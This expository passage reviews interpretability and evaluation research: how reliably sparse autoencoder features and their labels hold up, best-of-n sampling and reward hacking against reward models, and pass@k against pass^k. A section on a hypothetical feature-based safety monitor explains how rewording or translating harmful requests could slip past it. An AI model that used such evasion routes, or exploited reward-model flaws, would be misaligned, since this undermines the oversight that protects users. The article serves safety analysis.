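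The second quantity, the feature's sensitivity, is harder to measure. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reported having trouble measuring it rigorously at scale. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured it without using labels, so a bad label could not lower a feature's score. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and defined sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

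The researchers applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label is only weak evidence that the feature activates reliably.

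Since each feature had only ten texts, some low scores could be due to chance. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 86%, which is about the average for autoencoders of this size, and the texts were independent, about ten of the 1,347 features would score 0.5 or less by chance. Practically none would score 0.2 or less, so chance explains only a small part of the result.

The new texts could also have been poor imitations. To check, people compared the original examples with texts that had failed to activate a feature, without knowing which texts were new. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate the feature. They rated only one failed text as unrelated.

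The choice of features is a more serious limitation. The researchers sampled 10,000 features at random but kept only the 2,061 that met two rules. A feature had to have at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens of text, and at least 90% of those examples had to still activate it after the researchers cut them to short snippets. The first rule excludes rare features, and the second excludes features that depend on long contexts. These rules make the test fairer to the features that remain, but the results may not hold for the other 79%. For example, a feature for an unusual kind of dangerous request could easily be too rare to qualify.

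Wider autoencoders, which have more features, had lower sensitivity. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The filter removed more features from the wider autoencoders, so the groups are not fully comparable, but the decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features activate. The decline also appeared in all seven types of autoencoder they tested on a smaller scale.

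One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, which Tian and colleagues illustrate with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many features active at once. On a passage about algebra, the autoencoder can reduce this penalty by leaving the mathematics feature inactive, since the algebra feature already implies mathematics. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on algebra, even though its strongest examples all still look like mathematics.

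### Other languages and other wording

A label such as "political leaders" seems to imply that a feature responds to that subject in any language. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence between them changes no words, so any difference in a feature's response must come from the script.

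Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose published labels described the content of the text. Then he measured how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Features inactive, layer 16 | Features inactive, layer 53 |
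|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, near the end of the network, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the reworded English ones. At layer 16 the difference was much smaller. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text most common in training, since English dominates the web and Serbian Cyrillic is rare there.

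The way features were selected exaggerates the gap between languages. Every feature had already responded to the sentence once in English and once in Russian, which gave those languages an advantage over Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, and at layer 53 features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The study also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss.

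Labels for abstract abilities may be even less reliable. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by choosing those that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 best candidates from each of several models and layers. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset, though some of the increases were small. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of candidates.

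The researchers then took 248 features that had passed this test and had another language model look for counterexamples. This model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the feature became almost inactive. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features represents reasoning itself, but it does not measure how often the features are wrong on ordinary text. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even a feature that was right on 99% of ordinary passages could have failed. Ma and colleagues also chose the candidate features by comparing activity on two kinds of text, not by the features' automatically written labels, so the failure rate does not apply to labels in general.

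### Do weak activations matter?

A label that fits only a feature's strong activations may still describe everything that matters if the weak ones are mostly noise. Templeton and colleagues come close to this view. They had a language model rate about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, from 0 (the label's concept is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the feature clearly identifies it). The passages with the strongest activations all matched the labels well, and the match got worse as activation weakened. Anthropic had seen the same decline in a much smaller model in 2023. The four features were not a representative sample, because the researchers had picked ones with straightforward meanings.

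Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the decline, only some of which would make weak activations meaningless. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might also have failed to separate two concepts, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

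They do expect very weak activations to mean little, for two reasons. The largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Also, setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without much increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the difference between its output and the model's real activity.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because reconstruction error is squared. Suppose 10% of a feature's activations have a strength of 10 and fit the label, while the other 90% have a strength of 1 and do not. The label then fits 10% of the activations, but 53% of the total if each activation is weighted by its strength, and 92% if each is weighted by its strength squared. When nothing else in the autoencoder compensates, removing an activation adds roughly its square to the error, so deleting all the weak activations would add only about 8% as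 much error as deleting every activation. A small rise in error therefore does not show that weak activations are rare or have no effect.

Critics of the Anthropic study focused on how many activations the labels leave out. *How Many Features are Active at Once?* judged from the published charts that the labels were trustworthy only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and that a small fraction of activations were that strong. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also noted that Anthropic displayed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength instead of deciles, and recommended reporting the share of activations in each interval. Without those shares, a reader can't tell whether an interval holds half of the activations or one in a thousand.

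Work on image classifiers suggests that a neuron's lowest activations are mostly noise but that many others below the top are not. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "building" or "sky", that best matched the parts of photographs where the neuron's activation fell in that range. Earlier studies had usually done this only for the top 0.5% of activations.

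In untrained networks, the search kept returning the same few labels, often just lists of colours. La Rosa and colleagues took these labels as a sign that a range of activity had no specific meaning. In a trained network, 93% of neurons had such a label in the lowest range, 37% in the second lowest, 1% in the third and none in the top two. Treating everything below the top range as noise would therefore discard a lot of activity that matches particular concepts.

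The concepts also changed across the ranges. Some neurons became more specialised as activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Others switched to an unrelated concept, such as from windmills to closets. An earlier study of only the top range had found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and found unrelated concepts in about 85%. These judgements were subjective, and the second test was stricter because a neuron passed only if all five labels were related.

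Researchers can test whether a network uses its weaker activations by masking one range at a time and counting how many of the network's predictions change. La Rosa and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that the network uses several ranges in its decisions, which is evidence against looking only at the top activations. But one range can contain many more activations than another, and removing them may disturb the network whether or not they represent a concept. The experiments used neurons in image classifiers, so the result may not apply to autoencoder features in language models.

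Whether weak activations matter depends partly on what a researcher wants from the feature. Pushing a model's output towards a concept involves setting the feature to a high value, so the top of the range matters most. A researcher who wants to explain the model's behaviour on ordinary text can't ignore weak activations, because they are the most common there. For a detector, counting weak activations helps if it catches more real cases than it adds false alarms.

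### A monitor that misses half of harmful requests

Suppose a company builds a safety monitor from a feature labeled "harmful requests". The company's service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The feature activates on half of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so the monitor raises 500 correct alarms and 999 false ones a day.

An auditor who reads the 20 strongest alarms might find that all 20 are harmful requests and conclude that the label is right. Reading all 1,499 alarms would reveal the false ones but none of the 500 harmful requests that the monitor missed. A request that raises no alarm still has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful, which is half the 1 in 1,000 chance for a request picked at random.

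The company could reduce false alarms by counting only strong activations, where the label is most reliable. If it set a threshold that kept only the strongest 30% of correct alarms, the monitor would catch 150 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

The effect of the misses also depends on how they are distributed across requests. If each rewording of a harmful request independently has a 50% chance of activating the feature, someone who tries three wordings has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The misses could instead be concentrated in certain languages. Suppose the feature activates on 60% of the 800 harmful requests in English but only 10% of the 200 in other languages. It still catches 500 of the 1,000 requests, but anyone who translates a request out of English may raise their chance of avoiding detection from 40% to 90%.

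Adding a second feature helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. If the first feature misses requests about explosives because of absorption, a feature for explosives should be active on exactly those requests, and the company can monitor both. If each feature catches half of all harmful requests, the two together catch 75% when their misses are independent, but only 50% when they miss the same requests. To find out how much the misses overlap, the company needs a set of harmful requests that it collected without using either feature.

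## What happens to real quality when the top-scoring answer of many is kept?

In best-of-n sampling, a model answers a prompt n times independently, and developers return only the answer that a reward model scores highest. Selection here changes what the model delivers, whereas researchers who label a feature from its strongest examples use selection to study the model. Best-of-n sampling requires no further training, and developers can select harder by raising n.

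The average score of the returned answer rises with n, but its real quality may not. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, as in the earlier example of the winner's curse, quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. In many experiments, quality rises at first and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that scores well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

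### How far selection shifts the output

Let an answer's rank u be the share of all the answers a model might give to a prompt that score lower than it. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The top-scoring of n random answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. Its rank therefore has density n u^(n−1) and average n/(n + 1). With n = 64, almost half of the returned answers come from the top-scoring 1% of what the model would write.

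Researchers usually measure the shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They work out how many times more likely selection has made each answer, take the natural logarithm, and average over the answers that selection returns. The unit is the nat. Selection makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n u^(n−1), so the divergence is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

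This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Even 60,000 answers give only about 10 nats.

The formula for the divergence does not include the reward model, so picking the answer that comes last alphabetically would shift the distribution as far as picking the one with the highest score. The divergence therefore measures how strongly developers select, not whether the selection improves the answers.

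The formula is exact if no two answers tie and each possible answer has a negligible probability. It is a good approximation for long answers, since a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that for short answers the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no" and does each half of the time, selection can at most double the probability of either answer, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Beirami's proof assumed that every answer has a different score, but according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), Youssef Mroueh later derived similar bounds without that assumption.

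### A model in place of human judges

Measuring real quality at large n would require a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the gold model, and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the answers it picked.

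Gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score is 0, the gold score of the selected answers followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the gain per unit of d when selection is weak, and β measures how quickly that gain shrinks as selection gets stronger. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). It returns to 0 at d = α/β, where the selected answers are no better than random ones. The table applies the formula to invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

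| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 answers, and quality would fall back to its starting point only when n reached about 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of ln n. A developer who tested n = 150 and n = 1,000 might not notice the decline.

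Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on an experiment that went up to 60,000. Its success there is more convincing than a good fit to the original data would be. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

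Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write high-scoring answers. The formula d(α − β ln d) fitted the reinforcement learning results best. Reinforcement learning produced much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization against the reward model. The two methods' results were more similar at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

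The experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, not from human judgement. The models all had the same basic architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's judgements. If the gold model overrates long answers, for example, the proxies will probably learn to do so too, and selecting for length would then look like a real improvement. Quality as people see it could therefore start to decline before gold scores do.

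### Why the highest scores decide the outcome

Gao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A small example shows that this can happen even when the measure is very good on nearly all answers.

Suppose that 99% of a model's answers have a true quality drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model. They have a true quality of −1, but always score higher than any ordinary answer. Best-of-n returns an ordinary answer only if the pool contains no exploits, which has probability 0.99^n. If M(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normals, the expected true quality is

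0.99^n × M(n) − (1 − 0.99^n).

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Expected quality if there were no exploits | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 2.34 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.83 | −0.7 |

Quality peaks at around n = 16 and then falls towards −1, which is worse than a random answer. In an ordinary test on random pairs of answers, the reward model would still pick the better one about 98% of the time, because only one pair in 50 contains an exploit.

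Making exploits rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If only one answer in 1,000 were an exploit, quality would peak at about 2.2, around n = 100, but would still fall toward −1 as n increased.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general case. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers with rank u. The expected quality of the returned answer is then

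V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

They prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that a higher score goes with lower quality over some range. Drawing one more answer mainly tests Q near the top 1/n of ranks, so a flaw that affects only the top 1% of answers has little effect at n = 4 but dominates the result at n = 256. This also means that a pool of limited size can't rule out a later decline. Even if quality is still rising at n = 100, the top 0.01% of answers could have a flaw, and very few pools of 100 would contain any of those answers.

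### Light and heavy tails

The exploits in this example are bad answers with huge errors. Quality can also decline when errors are unrelated to it, depending on how common very large errors are. Suppose an answer scores 10. Its error is 10 if its true quality is 0, and 9 if its true quality is 1. With standard normal errors, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a high score is strong evidence of quality, and the evidence gets stronger as the score rises.

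Suppose the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x⁴ when x is large. An error of 9 is then only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100. A score of 100 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer has quality 0 and an error of 100 or quality 1 and an error of 99. Such errors are heavy-tailed, which means the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

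In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about how the average true quality of the selected answers changes as selection gets stricter. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and assume that V and X are independent. They model selection as keeping only answers that score above a threshold t, so raising t makes selection stricter.

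For heavy tails, they assume that V has a finite average and that X is subexponential. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two errors is enormous, one of them is almost always responsible. They also assume that very high quality is much rarer than very large errors: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0. Then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

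When errors in the score have heavy tails, extreme selection can be no better in the limit than choosing at random. The average quality of the selected answers instead grows without limit if the error X has light tails and the true quality V has a finite average but no upper limit. Light tails here means that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

Gui and colleagues study the same question when quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the selected answer's quality approaches that limit as the number of answers grows, while with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of error, quality levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum.

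None of these independent errors can make keeping the top-scoring answer worse than choosing at random in the long run. In the exploit example, it does become worse than random choice because the errors are concentrated on bad answers. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can have this effect if they vary most among the worst answers. In one of their simulations where quality declined, the scorer still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

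The main concern is therefore the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't rule out a decline in real quality. If the exploits in the earlier example scored 6 instead of infinity, the scores would have no heavy tail, yet the exploits would still outscore practically every ordinary answer.

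Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning, where developers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model. They prove that the penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed. A model can give answers with enormous scores so rarely that its divergence stays near zero, yet its average score becomes arbitrarily high. Its average quality is then no better than the original model's.

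### How often does quality fall in practice?

The evidence is mixed, partly because the studies use different reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Real quality rarely declined, and only in code generation. But a pool of 32 answers can't reveal a decline that begins at 100 answers.

They also had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, and had four reward models score the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no decline in accuracy was statistically significant. When they were given only the answer, the answers that one reward model scored highest on the harder set were most accurate at n = 4 and 6 percentage points less accurate at n = 256. Accuracy did not decline significantly when the researchers hid the question but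 kept its place in the input, so the missing question was apparently not the cause. The unfamiliar format may have been enough to distort the scores.

In robot experiments, researchers can control the scorer's errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that proposes movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulation predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers gave this second simulation wrong object positions or made its arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

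Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulation, the share reached 49.8%, so the errors removed about half of the benefit on average. Results were much worse on some tasks, such as a group involving simulated human hands, where safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, so the average is a better guide to its usual size.

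Rejecting every movement that the faulty simulation predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. When the researchers applied this rule to the same set of decisions, it let through an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the simulation wrongly predicted to be safe.

### Stopping before the decline

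The simplest remedy is to choose from fewer answers, which means using a smaller n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality starts to fall as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold from a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of quality. It converts the scores to ranks and finds the n at which V(n), the estimated true quality, stops rising.

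Soft best-of-n lets developers adjust how strongly selection favors the top score. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every answer in the pool has an equal chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, keeps the top-scoring answer but draws a random number of answers. It gives almost the same distribution as the theoretical best trade-off between score and divergence, and developers have only one setting to tune.

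In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scores correct except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They then trained small reward models on the judgements of a larger one, as Gao and colleagues had done. Wherever quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. Some reward models were so poor that any selection lowered quality, and for those the best setting was λ = 0.

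Soft selection had a smaller effect in the robot study. With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly in the faulty simulation, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. No single setting was best for every kind of error. Aminian and colleagues also find, in both theory and experiments, that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the expected quality of the returned answer has at most one turning point as n grows. A simple example shows that this stronger claim is wrong. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. Expected quality is 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.07 for n = 30 and 0.99 for n = 5,000. A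 developer could find the threshold by stopping at the first decline if Q has a single peak, but would have to check that it does.

### Is best-of-n the wrong rule?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that tuning n is sometimes not enough. They compare the selected answers with those of an ideal model, and call the shortfall in expected true reward the regret. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the original model's answers. Another quantity, the coverage C, measures how much more likely the ideal model makes its answers than the original model does, averaged over the ideal model's answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a regret of at most

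C/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the ideal model's. The second term grows, because selection can make a rare, badly overrated answer up to n times as likely. The best choice of n balances the two and gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n can't improve on that rate, whereas the best possible method has a regret proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method, ignoring constants.

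Best-of-n reaches the better rate if no single answer is much more likely under the ideal model than under the original one. This condition is stricter than good average coverage. It holds more easily when every answer is either right or wrong, because the ideal model can then spread its probability over all the right answers.

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff and never returns answers below the cutoff. It calculates the cutoff from the pool of answers, then accepts each answer with a probability that depends on its score. A setting β limits how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more answers does not keep strengthening the selection for high reward-model scores. For a fixed β, the guarantee on regret holds however large n becomes.

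The new method's measured advantage was smaller than one might expect from the theory. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each problem and tested 12 combinations of three tasks and four reward models. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. The new method had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also put best-of-n at a disadvantage by choosing the best β for each combination while keeping n fixed. Even so, best-of-n improved on a single answer in 10 of the 12 combinations.

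### Expected reward or win rate?

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, later argued that its criticism of best-of-n depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces expected reward with the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the selected answer to an ordinary one. It also measures the reward model's error as the share of answer pairs the model ranks wrongly. Sriraman and Block make these changes because developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical reward to estimate.

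Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that only samples and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor. The method of Huang and colleagues can be much worse. The theorems concern different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Still, Sriraman and Block conclude that the earlier advice against best-of-n may be overstated. They add that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer samples in the earlier experiments.

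They agree that keeping the top-scoring of too many answers still leads to reward hacking. They propose drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M, where M stays fixed as n grows. They prove that this rule keeps the best achievable guarantee for a suitable M and does not get worse as n grows, but they report no experiments.

In the exploit example, with M = 20 and a very large pool, the rule picks from the top 5% of answers, one in five of which is an exploit. Expected quality is about 1.5, slightly better than the 1.36 that best-of-n reaches at its peak. With M = 100, the top 1% consists entirely of exploits and expected quality is −1, so the developer still has to choose M, even though they no longer have to limit n.

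Win rate also counts every loss equally, however bad the answer is. If the exploits in the example had a quality of −1,000 instead of −1, expected quality at n = 256 would fall from −0.7 to about −920, but the win rate against a random answer would fall only from 23% to 8%. Win rate may be the more meaningful measure for a writing assistant, but it is a poor one for a system whose worst answers could do serious harm.

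### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Block also co-wrote *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which changes the scores instead of the selection rule. Yu, Wu and Block criticise the method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative, because that method limits all departures from typical answers, whether or not they exploit the reward model. Their alternative, called caution, is meant to identify the answers on which the reward model is unreliable.

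They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions should be good on answers like those and poor on unfamiliar ones, so they use the prediction error as a measure of uncertainty. The adjusted score is

reward score − λ × prediction error,

and the method returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the second network requires prompts and answers but no human ratings.

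The researchers tested caution with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a varied set of difficult reasoning problems. They trained the second network only on school mathematics. The table lists the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
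| Reward score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the caution penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by almost 10 percentage points. It also beat the peak accuracy of the reward score alone, so choosing a smaller n would not have achieved as much. Accuracy still declined as n grew, but by less. On the other two tasks, the best method ignored the reward score and returned the most familiar-looking answer. The reward model was apparently so unreliable on these problems that using its scores made the selected answers worse.

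The method worked well only when the second network predicted the reward model's own activity. When the researchers trained it to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on school mathematics at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same series of tests.

The penalty may be detecting something simpler than reward hacking, such as bad formatting. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives examples from two problems with 1,000 answers each. On one problem, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th. On the other, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. If many of the reward model's mistakes were of this kind, some of the improvement could come from filtering out badly formatted answers. A penalty for unfamiliarity would also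 lower the score of a correct answer that used an unusual method, and it would miss an exploit that resembled the model's typical answers.

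## What do best-of-n scores and reward-model benchmarks leave out?

Published results about selection can mislead in two opposite ways. Readers may mistake the best of several answers reported in an evaluation for a typical one. Developers may rely on a reward model to pick the most extreme answer from a large pool because a benchmark showed that it scores ordinary answers accurately.

### One success in five tries, or five

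Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it solves the task on all k tries. If a model solves a task on 30% of its tries, and the tries are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and its pass^5 is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

Pass@k is the better measure when there is a reliable way to check the answers. For example, a programmer with good tests can have a model write five versions of a program and keep one that works. When nobody checks the answers, the user depends on every one of them, so pass^k is the better measure.

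Running exactly k tries per task gives a noisy estimate. Researchers can instead draw a larger number of answers n, count the correct ones c, and work out what share of all possible sets of k answers would succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, 92% of the possible sets of five contain at least one correct answer, and no set contains five correct answers. Both estimates are unbiased, so averaging over many tasks removes most of the noise.

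These formulas apply to one task at a time. If a model always solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, and its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 30%. Calculating them from its average accuracy of 30% would give 83% for pass@5 and 0.2% for pass^5. Real models succeed more often on some tasks than others, so calculating from the average makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low.

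### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). To pass a family on the strictest measure, a model must answer all four versions correctly on repeated tries.

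The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on a measure that required only one success in four tries. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. The gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have only a 61% chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right (four questions, each answered four times). The best models passed far more than 61% of families, so their errors must be concentrated on certain questions. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers.

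The exam is a selection of extreme cases. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to a person. The models therefore probably have a lower error rate on easy questions in general. But the selection doesn't explain the difference between 97% and 86%, since both come from the same questions.

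This difference matters most when a model works through many steps without supervision, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If each step independently has a 97% chance of success and one error ruins the task, the model will fail most tasks of 23 steps or more.

The same arithmetic applies to safety. A model that describes its own work honestly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of being honest in all of 20 independent reports. For harmful requests, pass^k is the chance that the model refuses all k attempts, so 1 − pass^k is the chance that an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once.

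### A correct answer in the pool may not be the one selected

Pass@n is also the highest accuracy that best-of-n can reach. If at least one of the n answers is correct, a perfect scorer will pick a correct one, but a real reward model may not. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested several leading reward models and found that pass@n rose quickly with n, while the accuracy of the selected answers often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. If a product uses a reward model to select from 100 answers, quoting pass@100 can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy.

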